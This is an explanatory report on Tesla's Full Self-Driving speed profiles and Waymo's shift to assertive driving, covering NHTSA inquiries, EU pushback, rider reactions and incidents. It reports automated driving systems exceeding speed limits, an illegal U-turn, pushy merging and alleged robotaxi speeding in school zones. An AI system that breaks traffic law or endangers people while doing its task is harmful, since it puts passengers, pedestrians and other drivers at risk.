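Until late 2025, users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) could set exactly how far above the speed limit the car might go. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* describe a change to profiles, with more assertive profiles allowing higher maximum speeds. Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists the profiles from slowest to fastest as Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth stays under the speed limit, and Mad Max changes lanes most often. The default is Sloth. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive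 Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that if the driver chooses another profile, the car remembers it.

In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max profile but did not ban it. The agency said that the human driver is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (quoted in Claims Journal, *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode*, 2025). That month it also opened an investigation that covers about 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). But the investigation is mainly about red lights and driving in the wrong lane, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) does not list speeding among the violations. The investigation was still open in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Slips*.

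The profiles give some drivers a ride that is neither lawful nor what they want. The Electrek reporter got a speeding ticket for driving 28 km/h over the limit with FSD engaged. He says he would have set the old maximum to 15 km/h over. Tesla's cars still have a speed setting, but it now only produces a warning and no longer limits the car's speed.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has indicated that the user-set maximum speed will not return and calls it an "anti pattern", according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, a Chinese news report from August 2026. The report adds that owners object to having one profile set both speed and lane-changing, and that the profiles can change with each update. The participants in Trende and colleagues' study, who combined early overtaking with brisk lane changes, would have objected to a single scale for the same reason. A driver who wants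 few lane changes at 10 km/h over the limit, or frequent ones at exactly the limit, may find no profile that fits.

Regulators in other countries may set different rules. Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’* reports that in June 2026 the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the European Union reject FSD until Tesla removes the system's ability to exceed speed limits. Five European countries had approved the system by then. A version of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* on Tesla's Chinese website describes a speed offset that the driver can set. In Australia, the fastest driving profile that The Driven lists is Hurry.

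*Tesla научится ездить «как вы»* ("Tesla will learn to drive 'like you'", 2026) reports that Musk said in July 2026 that FSD would learn each owner's habits, including their choice of lane. If the system learns from owners' own driving, its design will rest on the assumption that people want a car to drive as they do, which several of the experiments contradict. It will also need a hard limit on speed, or it may learn to speed from owners who do.

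### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to be known for extreme politeness. By late 2025 the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive". Ludwick told Bindley that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. He explained the change in terms of traffic and the growth of the service, and gave no evidence that passengers wanted it.

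Riders' reactions were mixed. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid taking them downtown because they got stuck, and now finds them as capable as an Uber driver. But she says they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to alarm her. In June 2026 a columnist for the Los Angeles Times described her taxi pushing into a queue of rush-hour traffic to turn left, which annoyed the other drivers. She called it a "jerk move" but did not consider it her fault. Passengers who benefit from pushy driving without feeling responsible for it may rate the ride highly, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether the car should drive that way.

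Assertive driving also led to at least one traffic violation. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, but at the time they could not ticket a car without a driver. Waymo did not comment on particular violations. It says that its cars should come to a full stop at stop signs, and that they have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Some of Waymo's limits apply even when they work against the passenger. SFist reports that in January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes while three people sat inside. The car would not move because he was too close, and the company's support staff told the passengers to stay inside. One of them said afterwards that riders deserved more protection. Letting the car push past would have helped them, but it could have injured the attacker or someone in the crowd outside. A passenger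 override would also have to handle cases where the person outside was only standing in the way.

Tesla's driverless taxis, unlike cars in Mad Max mode, have no supervising driver for NHTSA to hold responsible. In October 2026 the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that the taxis speed in active school zones. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, the petition cites three videos and mentions no crashes or injuries, and the review is not yet a formal investigation. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open one.
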